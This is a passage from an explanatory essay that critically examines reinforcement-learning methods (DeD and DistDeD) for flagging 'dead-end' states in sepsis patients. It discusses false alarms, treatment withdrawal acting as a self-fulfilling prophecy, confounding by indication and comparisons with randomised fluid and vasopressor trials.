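Killian and colleagues call a flagged state a dead-end, which is the hardest use of the label to defend. The 745 survivors flagged at α = 0.1 had by definition not reached a dead-end, unless they died after the 48-hour limit. DistDeD was therefore wrong about more than 80 per cent of the patients it placed in a dead-end, compared with about 63 per cent for DeD.

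The table also shows that the estimated values are not reliable probabilities. DeD and DistDeD at α = 0.3 should both flag patients at a risk of 15 per cent, yet DistDeD flags twice as many of those who died and four times as many survivors. At α = 1, a flag should require a risk of 50 per cent for the median treatment, but only 36 per cent of flagged patients died. This suggests that DistDeD's values are too pessimistic, whereas DeD's in 2021 were too optimistic. The comparison is not exact, because clinicians may have chosen better treatments than the median one, but the penalty and the extra deaths in training both make the estimates more pessimistic.

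### What "10 hours earlier" means

The warning times come from the same fixed thresholds. For DeD, the researchers used the yellow thresholds from 2021, which Fatemi and colleagues had chosen for other patients and four-hour steps. For DistDeD, they chose new thresholds using the new validation patients. DistDeD's first flag comes up to 20 hours before DeD's, depending on α, and the abstract gives the average as 10 hours.

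Any alarm goes off earlier if it is made more sensitive. DistDeD at α = 0.1 is not far from flagging every patient on arrival, since it should go off at a risk of 5 per cent and the average patient in the study had a risk of 13.5 per cent. A fair comparison would set both methods to flag the same share of survivors and then measure how long before death each one gives its warning. At α = 1 the shares are fairly close, 16 and 11 per cent, but the paper's headline figure does not come from a comparison matched this way.

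Killian and colleagues also report that the lead is "very similar" for survivors and non-survivors, and they present this as a sign that DistDeD works in different contexts. But if the method were picking up early signs of dying, we would expect a larger lead for patients who died. A lower threshold would produce a similar lead in both groups. A lead over DeD also exists only for patients whom both methods flagged, and DeD flagged only 68 of the 167 who died.

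The researchers acknowledge the trade-off and would let clinicians choose α and the thresholds according to how much risk they accept. They prefer comparing all thresholds over picking one by eye, which they call tedious and inexact. They make no causal claims about the treatments and describe the work as a proof of concept. The researchers hope that detecting more deaths will make up for the extra false alarms, but this is harder to accept at the sensitive settings, where nearly all the additional alarms are false.

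### Later work on hospital records

No independent group appears to have re-tested DeD or DistDeD on hospital records. Killian's project page, *safety critical offline rl*, lists only the 2021 and 2023 papers. It describes the framework as applicable to sepsis, diabetes and other conditions, but the patients in both papers had sepsis. The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* mentions DeD in one sentence. At the time of their 2023 paper, Killian and colleagues were working with clinicians to apply DistDeD to real healthcare problems, which may lead to a proper test.

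Several related studies have used hospital records to rule out treatments or to learn from deaths. The closest is by Shirali and colleagues, who describe their goal as similar to that of Fatemi and colleagues. Shirali's method first removes treatments that look inferior, then trains a system to choose among the rest. DeD instead flags any treatment whose risk is high, even when every alternative is worse.

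The researchers decide which treatments to remove using changes in the SOFA score and in lactate, which are available throughout a patient's stay. They suspect that these signals, though too noisy to define the best treatment, are good enough to identify bad ones. Nobody knows how much weight to give each signal, so the method draws many possible weightings at random and removes a treatment if it is almost never a good choice under any of them. The choice among the remaining treatments depends only on survival.

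They tested this on 20,912 stays in MIMIC-III, with the same 25 treatments. The mildest setting left about 20 treatments per state, and these included the clinicians' choice 95 per cent of the time. With about 12 left, the figure was 83 per cent, and with about four left, 49 per cent. All of these are well above chance, since four treatments picked at random would include the clinicians' choice only 16 per cent of the time. But the strictest setting ruled out about half of the clinicians' choices, and the records can't show whether those choices were mistakes.

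At the middle setting, most of the removed treatments were extreme doses or combinations such as little fluid with a lot of vasopressor, which the researchers call incoherent. But a clinician may choose that combination on purpose for a patient who has already had enough fluid.

Shirali and colleagues also estimated how well patients would do under the final system, by giving more weight to recorded stays in which clinicians treated patients as the system would. On a scale from −100 (every patient dies within 90 days) to 100 (every patient survives), the strictest setting scored 66, compared with 52 for the clinicians. This would mean that mortality fell from 24 to 17 per cent. However, the standard error is 19, so the difference may be due to chance. They compared their system with other methods that recommend treatments, but not with DeD.

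*Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024) presents PosNegDM, which learns from the stays of both patients who survived and patients who died. Like DeD, it learns from deaths, but it uses them to recommend treatments rather than to identify ones to avoid.

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) is closer to the search for dangerous states. Its method uses sepsis and ventilation records to learn which states clinicians seem to avoid, and penalises them. In sepsis, the resulting policy never chose doses that were too high for the patient or changed doses too suddenly. The researchers had defined both behaviours as unsafe beforehand, so this result shows that the policy stayed within their limits, but not that patients would have lived longer.

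## What the charts show and what counts as death

Flags agree fairly well with deaths in both hospital studies, but measurements alone can't show whether a flagged patient was beyond help. Fatemi and colleagues therefore compared the estimated values for three patients who died with excerpts from nurses' and radiologists' notes, and concluded that the notes "confirm existence of dead-ends". But in all three charts, staff and families also discuss limiting or ending treatment, so these deaths may not have been due to illness alone.

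### Patient 262011

The main example is a patient with pneumonia whose record runs from step 0 to step 17. Two terms recur in the notes. A do-not-resuscitate order means staff will not try to restart the heart if it stops. "Comfort measures only" means staff relieve pain and distress but no longer try to prolong life.

| Step | What the staff wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | X-ray shows pneumonia, fluid in the lungs or both; concern about fluid overload |
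| 2 | Patient lethargic; family wants full support, including a ventilator; staff continue the sepsis protocol |
| 4 | Staff put the patient on a ventilator; the next X-ray looks somewhat worse |
| 6 | Blood pressure fell soon after the ventilator was started, and staff began vasopressin, a vasopressor; lactate rising; comfort care possible after the brother's visit that night |
| 8–9 | Full treatment continues |
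| 11 | Patient unresponsive; lactate falling; brother leans toward comfort care |
| 12 | Brother and sister want to withdraw life support |
| 15 | Do-not-resuscitate order; comfort care possible if nothing improves within 24 hours |
| 17 | Patient still on the ventilator; family undecided |

The patient's estimated values drop sharply between steps 5 and 6 and don't recover. Fatemi and colleagues note that this happened 4 to 8 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis at step 7. But researchers set that onset time afterwards by applying a rule to the records. The nurses were already following a sepsis protocol at step 2, about 20 hours before step 7, so the drop gave no early warning of sepsis.

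The value didn't fall before the staff became alarmed, either. They had started the ventilator two steps earlier, and probably the vasopressin too, since the blood pressure fell soon after. The state is based partly on both treatments. The low value and the note about comfort care belong to the same four-hour step, so we can't tell which came first. But in this example, the networks' estimates and the staff's outlook worsened at about the same time.

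### The other two charts

Patient 270174 had a hernia with dying tissue in the abdominal wall. At step 6 staff gave large volumes of fluid for low blood pressure, could no longer feel the pulses in the feet, and recorded a do-not-resuscitate order. By step 9 the vasopressors and the ventilator were at their maximum. At step 14 a nurse wrote that the patient's blood had become less acidic, though the patient still needed maximum support. Eight hours later the family asked for comfort care, and the patient died soon after.

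Patient 235403 had liver failure and bleeding in the gut. Staff obtained a do-not-resuscitate order at step 5, in the same note that reports better oxygen levels. His kidneys and other organs then got worse, and at step 17 staff planned to take him off the ventilator and give only comfort care.

A do-not-resuscitate order alone doesn't mean treatment has ended. As *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* explains, a patient may decline a ventilator and still accept vasopressors. Staff kept treating all three patients intensively for at least a day after first mentioning such an order or comfort care.

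### What three charts can support

The three patients are a tiny share of the 282 in the test group who died, and Fatemi and colleagues give no rule for choosing them. Because all three died, their charts can't show how often a low value is a false alarm. The charts also give no information about the majority of dying patients, who had no flag four hours before death.

The researchers also plotted each patient's states on a map of all the states in the test data, and report that some areas seem to correspond to dead-ends. This is weak support because the map and the values use the same 64 numbers.

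A stronger test would randomly sample flagged and unflagged patients, including survivors. Clinicians who didn't know the values or the outcomes would read each chart and mark when, if ever, they thought recovery had become impossible. The most useful charts might be those of the eight or so survivors who were in a red state four hours before their last record.

Even then, the reading would compare one prediction with another, because a nurse who writes that comfort care may follow is recording what the staff and family expect.

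### The last record stands for death

Fatemi and colleagues count a death only if it occurs within 48 hours of the patient's last observation, and they treat that observation as the death. They note that this covers cases where staff disconnect life support or a patient asks for treatment to stop.

Patient 262011, for example, was alive on a ventilator at the time of the last note, with the family still undecided. Records in this study have at most 18 steps, so this one probably ended because the observation window closed. The D-network's training rule still gives the final transition a reward of −1, as if the patient had died in that step.

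If the family had continued treatment for three more days and the patient had then died, the death would have come after the 48-hour limit, and the same 18 steps would have counted as a recovery.

The 48-hour rule may miss many later deaths. It counts 9.6 per cent of patients here as having died, whereas about 24 per cent died within 90 days in the similar group of MIMIC-III patients studied by Shirali and colleagues. If that rate held here, about 2,800 of the 17,730 "survivors" would have died within 90 days, though some of those deaths would have had little to do with the sepsis.

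These late deaths make dangerous states look safer, because a patient who was past saving but lived for another week counts as evidence that the state is survivable. Deaths after a decision to stop treatment make states look more dangerous.

### Deaths that follow a decision

Most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, according to *Knowing when to stop* (Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2011). A French study of several hospitals, cited in *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality*, found that such decisions were made for 52 per cent of patients who died in intensive care and 14 per cent of all those admitted. These figures are more than a decade old, and the practice varies between countries and hospitals. *Predicting 30-day mortality in intensive care unit patients*, a study of stroke patients, notes that withdrawing treatment has become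 more common in European units.

None of these figures is for the Boston hospital, and neither dead-end study reports how many deaths followed such a decision. If the French share applied to the 2021 study, about 980 of its 1,881 deaths would have followed such a decision.

When staff withdraw support because they expect a patient to die, the death can look like proof that they were right. Wilkinson (2009), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in intensive care*, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that independently makes the predicted outcome more likely. Such a prediction can be true. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives the example of two imaginary patients, Avery and Blake, who both die after staff withdraw treatment because of a poor prognosis. Avery would have died anyway, so the decision changed only how the death came about, but for Blake it changed the outcome.

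Their records would look the same. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* makes this point using the case of a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If his doctors were wrong about his chances, nobody would find out, because he died and could not prove them wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 patients reach the same flagged state, and 20 of them would survive with full care. Staff withdraw support from 60 patients, whose chance of surviving with full care is the same as the others', and all 60 die. Of the other 40, a fifth survive, or 8 patients. The recorded risk of death in this state is therefore 92 per cent instead of 80, and the state's value in the death copy falls from −0.80 to −0.92.

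We couldn't recover the true survival rate from the records alone. The 60 patients might all have died anyway, making the rate 8 per cent, or they might all have lived, making it 68 per cent.

The Bellman equation then carries the error back to earlier states. Suppose 30 per cent of the patients in an earlier state move on to the flagged one, and the rest recover. The earlier state's true risk is 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24, just below the red-flag threshold of 0.25. Using the recorded figure gives 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.276, which is above the threshold, although the earlier treatment is the same.

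Ending vasopressors could in principle be less of a problem, because zero vasopressor is one of the 25 treatments. The networks can learn that stopping the drug is deadly without rating the state as hopeless. But taking a patient off a ventilator isn't among the treatments, and the decision may come after the last record. If there was such a decision for patient 262011, it must have come then. The death then counts against the last fluid and vasopressor doses the patient received.

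Now add 900 patients without a flag, 45 of whom die. We can calculate how well the flag predicts death with and without the withdrawals:

| | Full care for everyone | Support withdrawn from 60 flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged patients | 80 | 92 |
| Share of all deaths that had a flag | 64% (80 of 125) | 67% (92 of 137) |
| Share of survivors who had a flag | 2.3% (20 of 875) | 0.9% (8 of 863) |
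| AUC | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Twelve more people die, yet the flag scores better on every measure. This effect could explain some of the accuracy reported for both dead-end methods, but nobody has measured how much.

Nobody used these methods to make decisions about the patients in the records, and clinicians withdrew treatment based on their own predictions. The problem remains because clinicians base their predictions partly on the same blood pressures and laboratory values that the networks use. Wilkinson makes the same point about new diagnostic tests. A test result that doctors never see can still be linked to death because it tends to occur with the signs that lead them to withdraw treatment.

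Withdrawing treatment can make a state look almost like a dead-end when it isn't one. In Wilkinson's example, patients have a 1 per cent chance of survival with full treatment, but only a tenth of families ask to continue, so survival falls to 0.1 per cent. Among 100 such patients on record, the chance of no survivors would be about 90 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if all of them had full treatment.

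Wilkinson doesn't think this makes withdrawal wrong. A family may reasonably refuse weeks of painful treatment for a 1 per cent chance, and some patients would consider survival with severe disability worse than death. In his example, death has a value of 0 and full recovery a value of 1. If continued treatment carries a 10 per cent chance of severe impairment (valued at −0.5) and a 10 per cent chance of a drawn-out death (valued at −0.3), stopping is better unless the chance of full recovery is above 8 per cent. DeD's rewards, by contrast, count any survival as a recovery. A death in the records may therefore reflect what a patient was willing to go through, as well as what treatment could achieve.

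### Accurate models that do harm

The effect gets stronger if clinicians act on a model's predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit.

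Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients have slow tumours, and 60 per cent of these survive with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 per cent survive with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it. The AUC is 0.60 when everyone gets radiotherapy. It rises to 0.71 when the new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, because fewer of the patients predicted to do badly now survive.

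van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a hospital that treated everyone alike starts to treat people differently according to the model. If a treatment helps every group and only patients with a good prognosis get it, the AUC stays the same or rises, however good or bad the model was to begin with. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Their proofs cover a single yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so they don't apply directly to 64-number states. But withdrawing life support from patients with a poor prognosis has the same structure.

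They also show that if a model's predicted risks are accurate both before and after a hospital adopts it, then either nobody's treatment changed, or treatment changed only for patients for whom it makes no difference.

Retraining on newer records can make things worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a chance above 10 per cent. These patients therefore don't get ECMO and die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0. A method that learns dead-ends from records could go through the same cycle.

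### How often are the predictions wrong?

Most of the direct evidence comes from patients with brain injuries. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* is reassuring because it reports no unexpected late recovery among patients who stayed on life support despite poor test results after a cardiac arrest. Staff there usually observed patients for at least seven days before deciding whether to continue life support, so a wrong prediction had more time to show than it would in a 72-hour record.

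*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review on severe brain injury, however, cites a study in which 14.5 per cent of patients who arrived with the lowest possible coma score had a good outcome six months later. In some documented cases, staff postponed withdrawing treatment so that the patient could donate organs, and the patient recovered well. The Neurocritical Care Society advises waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment, because early predictions are so uncertain.

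Neither result shows how often doctors are wrong about sepsis, where they judge whether organs are failing more than whether the patient will wake up. Even a long run of deaths is weaker evidence of futility than it seems. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* cites a proposed definition of a futile treatment as one that failed in the last 100 cases, which rules out a survival rate above about 3 per cent. If staff withdrew support from 60 of those 100 patients, only the other 40 tested the treatment, and 40 deaths in a row rule out only a survival rate above about 7 per cent.

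### Removing the decision from the data

The simplest remedy is to leave out the patients whose support was withdrawn, but this overstates survival if staff withdrew support from the sicker patients. In the worked example, staff chose the 60 without regard to their chances, so leaving them out gives the right answer of 20 per cent, or 8 of the other 40. Suppose instead that staff chose sicker patients, of whom only 6 would have survived, while 14 of the other 40 do. The true figure is still 20 per cent, but the records show 14 per cent and leaving out the 60 gives 35 per cent.

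The stroke study tried this by re-running its mortality model without the patients whose support had presumably been withdrawn, and the estimates were similar. But privacy rules kept the researchers from reading individual files, so they couldn't check how many withdrawals their definition missed.

*Censoring* keeps more of the data. Researchers end a patient's record at the decision and treat what would have happened next as unknown, instead of counting a death. They then give extra weight to similar patients who stayed on full treatment, to represent those who didn't. For DeD, this would mean removing the final −1 and estimating the state's value from the patients who continued. Censoring works only if the data include the reasons for the decision. The 44 variables don't include the family's wishes, which decided much of what happened to patient 262011. Also, if staff withdraw support from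 everyone in some state, no patients remain to represent them, and the networks' estimates would have to be extrapolated from other states.

Another option is to model the decision itself, for example by adding withdrawal as a 26th treatment. Its value would be close to −1 almost everywhere, and the state's value would come from the other 25. The networks could then learn that withdrawal often follows a state without counting that state as hopeless. This has the same weakness as leaving patients out, because the patients who continued may have been healthier in ways that nobody recorded. It is also unclear when the decision took place. For patient 262011, it could have been at the nurse's remark at step 6, the family's wish at step 12, the order at step 15 or some point after the record ended. Staff may also treat a patient differently before the decision, once they expect to stop treatment.

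A family needs to know how the chance of survival would differ between, say, another week on a ventilator and a 48-hour trial. A mortality score doesn't give this, because it reflects whatever mixture of care earlier patients received. *Mortality prediction models, causal effects, and end-of-life decision making* (Maley and colleagues, 2020) deals with this gap between prediction and the effect of a decision. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment plan. Ideally, these models should learn from randomised trials. If they learn from ordinary records, their predictions again depend on the records including everything that influenced the choice of treatment.

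Randomising patients with a poor prognosis to continue or stop intensive care would reveal their true death rate with continued treatment, but Wilkinson considers this unethical, as he does overriding families' wishes for the same purpose. He suggests studying patients who continued treatment against the odds, for instance because their families insisted or their hospital rarely withdraws support. They may be younger or fitter than the rest, so he regards their survival rate as an estimate of the most that treatment could achieve. This limit is useful for identifying dead-ends, since a state in which even these patients almost never survive is a much better candidate than one in which most deaths followed a decision to stop treatment.

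## Do the flagged treatments cause harm?

Fatemi and colleagues write that 12 per cent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients "reduce their chances of survival". This means that the same patients would have been more likely to survive with a different dose of fluid or vasopressor. The hospital records can't support this causal claim. Patients who got flagged treatments died more often, but clinicians give the strongest treatments to patients who are already doing badly. Randomised trials of fluids and vasopressors avoid this problem, and so far they have found little difference in deaths between the strategies they compared.

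### A harmless drug that looks deadly

*Confounding by indication* is the bias that arises when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. In intensive care, clinicians often give a treatment because the patient is getting worse.

Suppose 2,000 patients have the same 64 numbers representing their state, but half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. 40 per cent of the severely ill patients die, as do 5 per cent of the mildly ill. Clinicians can see the difference at the bedside, so they give a certain drug to 80 per cent of the severe patients and 10 per cent of the mild ones, although the drug has no effect.

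| | Got the drug | Died | Did not get it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 320 | 200 | 80 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 900 | 45 |
| All | 900 | 325 (36%) | 1,100 | 125 (11%) |

The drug appears to triple the risk of death. A D-network trained on these patients would give it a value of −0.36, below the red-flag threshold of −0.25, while going without it would get a value of −0.11, which raises no flag. The true value is −0.225 for both, which would raise a yellow flag. The R-network would confirm the false warning because it learns from the same patients.

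Even a useful drug would be flagged. If it prevented a quarter of the deaths among the patients who got it, about 244 of the 900 would still die, or 27 per cent. It would have to prevent more than two-thirds of the deaths to look as good as giving no drug.

More records don't help, since two million patients would give the same percentages. The conservative penalty in the 2023 method doesn't help either, because it acts mainly on treatments that clinicians rarely give, and 45 per cent of these patients got the drug.

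Measuring severity would reduce the bias, but an imperfect measure removes little of it. Suppose the state also includes a blood test that is positive in 80 per cent of severe patients and 20 per cent of mild ones. Among patients who test positive, 39 per cent die with the drug and 21 per cent without it. Among those who test negative, 28 per cent die with the drug and 7 per cent without it. On average, the drug still seems to add 19 percentage points to the risk of death, compared with 25 when the test is not included.

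The same bias can make the state itself look too safe. The Bellman equation uses the best treatment in the next state, so a treatment that leads to this state gets a risk of 11 per cent instead of the correct 22.5 per cent. The networks would get the correct figure if they averaged over what clinicians actually did. Records can therefore give a fair estimate of how many patients in a state die under usual care, even when they can't show whether a treatment contributed.

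### When a value describes an effect

In Theorem 1, the transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ describes what happens if clinicians give treatment $a$. The records contain something different, the share of patients who moved to $s'$ among those for whom clinicians chose $a$. The learned values describe the effects of treatments only if these two numbers are equal, which requires several conditions:

- Nothing outside the state influences both the choice of treatment and the patient's survival. This has to be true at every step, because a value also depends on later treatments.
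- Some patients in each state got each treatment. Otherwise the network has to extrapolate.
- Each of the 25 categories represents one treatment. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a grid of 25 in which the top fluid level covers everything from two litres in four hours upward. Patients in such a category may have had very different doses.
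- The measurements in the state come from before the treatment. Averaging over fixed intervals can reverse the order, as Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found for over 70 per cent of the paired glucose readings and insulin changes that fell in the same interval.

The 2021 study clearly does not meet the first condition. Its record of the patient's state includes blood pressure, laboratory values and earlier doses, but not X-ray findings, the type of bacteria, or how the patient looked to the nurse. Any of these could lead a clinician to raise a dose, and all are related to survival.

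In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi give insurance status and lifestyle as further examples of information that influences treatment. They say they are making no causal claim about the treatments. This disclaimer does little to weaken the warnings about states, because a clinician can use a sign of danger without knowing its cause. It is harder to reconcile the disclaimer with the warnings about treatments, because advice to avoid a treatment is useful only if the patient would do better without it.

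### Similar averages before the first flag

Fatemi and colleagues argue against confounding. Survivors and non-survivors had similar averages before the first flag, which they take as evidence that the two groups were not inherently different. If so, something that happened later, perhaps the treatment, would have to explain why only some of them died.

In the example of the harmless drug, all 2,000 patients are in the same state, so the survivors and the patients who died look exactly alike in the data before treatment. Yet 400 of the 450 who died were severely ill (89 per cent), compared with 600 of the 1,550 survivors (39 per cent). Similar averages show that the measurements can't tell the two groups apart, but they don't rule out confounding, which is caused by differences the measurements miss.

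The researchers also compare the wrong groups, survivors and non-survivors. To find out whether a treatment does harm, we have to compare patients who got it with patients who didn't, and those two groups should be alike at the start. Survivors and non-survivors can each include both patients who got the flagged treatment and patients who didn't, so a similarity between them doesn't show how clinicians chose whom to treat.

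The values fall as doses rise, before the flag, so Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment "may play a role in entering dead-ends". But clinicians raise doses when blood pressure falls, so a patient who is getting worse for some other reason would show the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether, within the four-hour step, the patient got worse before or after the dose went up. MIMIC's hourly vital signs may make this possible for many patients.

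### Whatever dose of fluid and vasopressor

The 25 treatments in DeD leave out most of what an intensive care unit does for sepsis, including antibiotics, procedures to remove the source of the infection, and ventilation. The 2026 guidelines from the Society of Critical Care Medicine and its partners contain 129 statements (SCCM, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, 2026). In ARISE FLUIDS, a trial of 963 patients in septic shock by Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), all patients had started antibiotics, 18 per cent had a procedure to remove the source of the infection, and 15 per cent went on a ventilator.

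Whether a state is a dead-end therefore depends on the rest of the care that patients get, and that care differs between hospitals.

Suppose patients with a perforated bowel have a 95 per cent risk of death without surgery and a 20 per cent risk with it, whatever fluid and vasopressor they get. In a hospital that operates on one in ten of them, the recorded risk is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 95 = 87.5 per cent. In a hospital that operates on nine in ten, it is 27.5 per cent. The patients are equally ill in both hospitals, but the first hospital's records make their state look nearly hopeless. A flag based on these records would not point to surgery, because surgery isn't one of the treatments the networks can compare.

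If researchers added surgery to the model as a treatment, the lowest achievable risk in both hospitals would be 20 per cent. Adding treatments can turn a dead-end into a survivable state, but it can't do the reverse, because more options never lower a patient's best chance. Any list of dead-ends may therefore shrink when researchers include another existing treatment or when someone invents a new one.

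A value of exactly −1 would mean that none of the patients in that state survived, including any who had surgery. A flag means less, because yellow starts at a risk of 15 per cent and red at 25. A state can therefore easily get a flag because too few patients had some other treatment.

The missing treatments can also distort the values of the 25 that are included. For example, surgical patients often need a lot of fluid during and after the operation. The networks may overvalue fluid if the operation saves these patients, or undervalue it if patients who need surgery are sicker than the rest.

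The method can't warn against putting a patient on a ventilator because the patient's state includes ventilation. The networks treat a clinician's decision to ventilate as something that happens to the patient, like a rise in lactate. The value they give a vasopressor therefore includes the chance that the patient will soon be on a ventilator.

### Randomised trials of the same treatments

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random, so hidden differences between the groups even out on average. If they randomly gave the harmless drug to 1,000 of the 2,000 patients, each group would have about 500 severe and 500 mild patients, and about 225 patients in each group would die. The groups would also start out with similar use of antibiotics, surgery and ventilation, although the treatment itself may change how much of this care patients need later.

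Fluid is a good test of what records can show, because earlier studies had linked larger volumes to harm in intensive care. *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock* cites this link as the reason for the CLASSIC trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,554 patients who had already received at least a litre of fluid to restricted or standard amounts. The restricted group got a median of 1.8 litres and the standard group 3.8 litres, according to HealthDay's *No Fewer Deaths Seen With Restricted IV Fluid for Septic Shock*. After 90 days, 42.3 per cent of the restricted group and 42.1 per cent of the standard group had died.

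The CLOVERS trial tested 24 hours of restricted fluid in patients with sepsis and low blood pressure. Peake and colleagues report that the researchers stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit, and that the restricted group had no fewer deaths by hospital discharge.

Of these trials, ARISE FLUIDS most closely tests the choice between fluid and vasopressor that DeD models. It ran in 51 emergency departments and other sites in three countries between 2021 and 2025. Patients still had low blood pressure after at least a litre of fluid and had lactate above 2 mmol/L. One group started a vasopressor at once and got only small amounts of fluid if needed. The other group got up to another litre first, and a vasopressor later if their blood pressure stayed low.

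Over 24 hours, the vasopressor group got a median of 1.1 litres of fluid and the fluids group 2.2 litres. In that time, 87 per cent of the vasopressor group got a vasopressor, compared with 68 per cent of the fluids group. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital, which was the main outcome. By day 90, 16.4 per cent of the vasopressor group and 14.4 per cent of the fluids group had died. Fluid in the lungs was more common in the fluids group (5.0 per cent against 0.6), but the researchers caution that staff knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have reported this complication more readily in the fluids group.

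Vasopressin, which clinicians often add when norepinephrine isn't enough, allows a more direct comparison of records with a trial. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) is an observational study of 155 patients in one hospital. The protocol was to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. Of the patients treated according to the protocol, 30.6 per cent died in hospital, compared with 52.6 per cent of the others.

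These two groups were probably not equally ill. The published percentages imply that about 63 of the 98 patients in the first group never reached the threshold dose of norepinephrine, so staff followed the protocol by not giving vasopressin. In the second group, about 38 of the 57 had reached it. Patients who need that much are in deeper shock. After adjustment for SOFA and several other factors, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high in the second group as in the first, but de Nadal warns that confounding by indication may remain.

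HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Ithan Peltan and colleagues of when to start vasopressin, with 3,959 patients. They randomised by hospital, comparing starting vasopressin at a low dose of other vasopressors (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute) with waiting until the dose reached 0.4. Within 28 days, 31.8 per cent of patients died with the earlier start and 33.0 per cent with the later one. That gap is about one percentage point, compared with 22 in the records, though the trial's question isn't identical to de Nadal's.

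| Trial | Patients | Strategies compared | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,554 | Restricted or standard fluid | 42.3% / 42.1% at 90 days |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 963 | Early vasopressor and little fluid, or more fluid first | 16.4% / 14.4% at 90 days |
| Vasopressin timing | 3,959 | Early or late vasopressin | 31.8% / 33.0% at 28 days |

Another trial, EVIS (2025), is under way in Britain, comparing early norepinephrine with usual care, including fluids, for up to 48 hours. It may not add much evidence on deaths. According to the registry history in DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis*, its organisers changed the main outcome from deaths within 30 days to days alive and out of hospital, and cut the target from 3,286 patients to about 1,005. The main data collection is due to finish in November 2026, according to the registry.

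### How much the trials rule out

These trials make it unlikely that moderate changes in fluid or the timing of vasopressors have a large effect on the average patient, but they don't rule out smaller effects. In ARISE FLUIDS, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 percentage points fewer deaths with early vasopressors to about 8 points more. For CLASSIC, a rough calculation gives an interval of 5 points in either direction.

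The harm that Fatemi and colleagues describe would be too small for such trials to detect. About 30 of the patients who died in their test group got a red-flagged treatment 24 hours before the end. Even if all of those treatments had been fatal mistakes, avoiding them would have reduced deaths from 282 to 252 among 2,942 patients, or from 9.6 to 8.6 per cent. The trials therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim.

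A treatment may also harm some patients and help others, leaving an average effect close to zero. DeD is meant to find such differences between states. ARISE FLUIDS found no meaningful differences by age, sex, lactate, severity, source of infection or earlier fluid, but these groups are broad, and the comparisons measured days out of hospital instead of deaths. The trials also left out extreme doses. The fluids group in ARISE FLUIDS got a median of 1.5 litres in the first six hours, while the top fluid level in Sun and Tang's grid starts at two litres in four hours.

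However, the trials show how accurate the estimates from records would have to be. If the real effects of these treatments are a few percentage points, a bias of 20 points, like the one in the harmless-drug example, would hide them.

### The comparison that is missing

Fatemi and colleagues report how many treatments got a red flag, but not which of the 25 treatments they were. That breakdown would help readers judge whether harm is plausible. If most flags were on the highest vasopressor doses, confounding by indication would be the most likely explanation, because clinicians usually turn to those doses when lower ones have failed. Flags on large volumes of fluid in patients whose lungs were already filling with fluid would be more worrying. If the flagged treatment was often no fluid and no vasopressor, the problem might be delayed treatment.

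For each flagged treatment, researchers would need to know what happened to similar patients who got the dose that clinicians would otherwise have chosen. The fifth-best treatment in the 2021 study can't provide this comparison, because the network picks it using the same estimates that are in doubt. Nurses' notes in MIMIC often give the reason for a change in treatment, so adding information from them to the patient state would make the patients being compared more alike.

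Researchers could also use the trials to check the networks. They could select patients in MIMIC who meet the entry criteria of ARISE FLUIDS and average the D-network's values for the two strategies. The networks would have to be trained on deaths within 90 days, as counted in the trial. In Sun and Tang's grid, the fluids group typically got the second-highest fluid level over the first four hours, and the vasopressor group got the lowest level above zero, with a vasopressor. Most of the difference in fluid between the groups arose in the first six hours, so a single step captures much of it. If the networks put the two strategies 20 points apart, their bias would be much larger than any average effect consistent with the trial. Close agreement with the trial would be encouraging, but it would cover only two of the 25 treatments, in patients from emergency departments.

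A direct test would randomise patients between a flagged treatment and a nearby dose, in states where clinicians already use both. Of 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three included a prospective trial in humans. Detecting a fall in deaths from 40 to 30 per cent would take about 350 patients in each group. In the 2021 test data, at most 47 of 2,942 patients got a red-flagged treatment 24 hours before the end, so a trial would probably have to recruit from many hospitals.

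## Irreversibility in safe reinforcement learning

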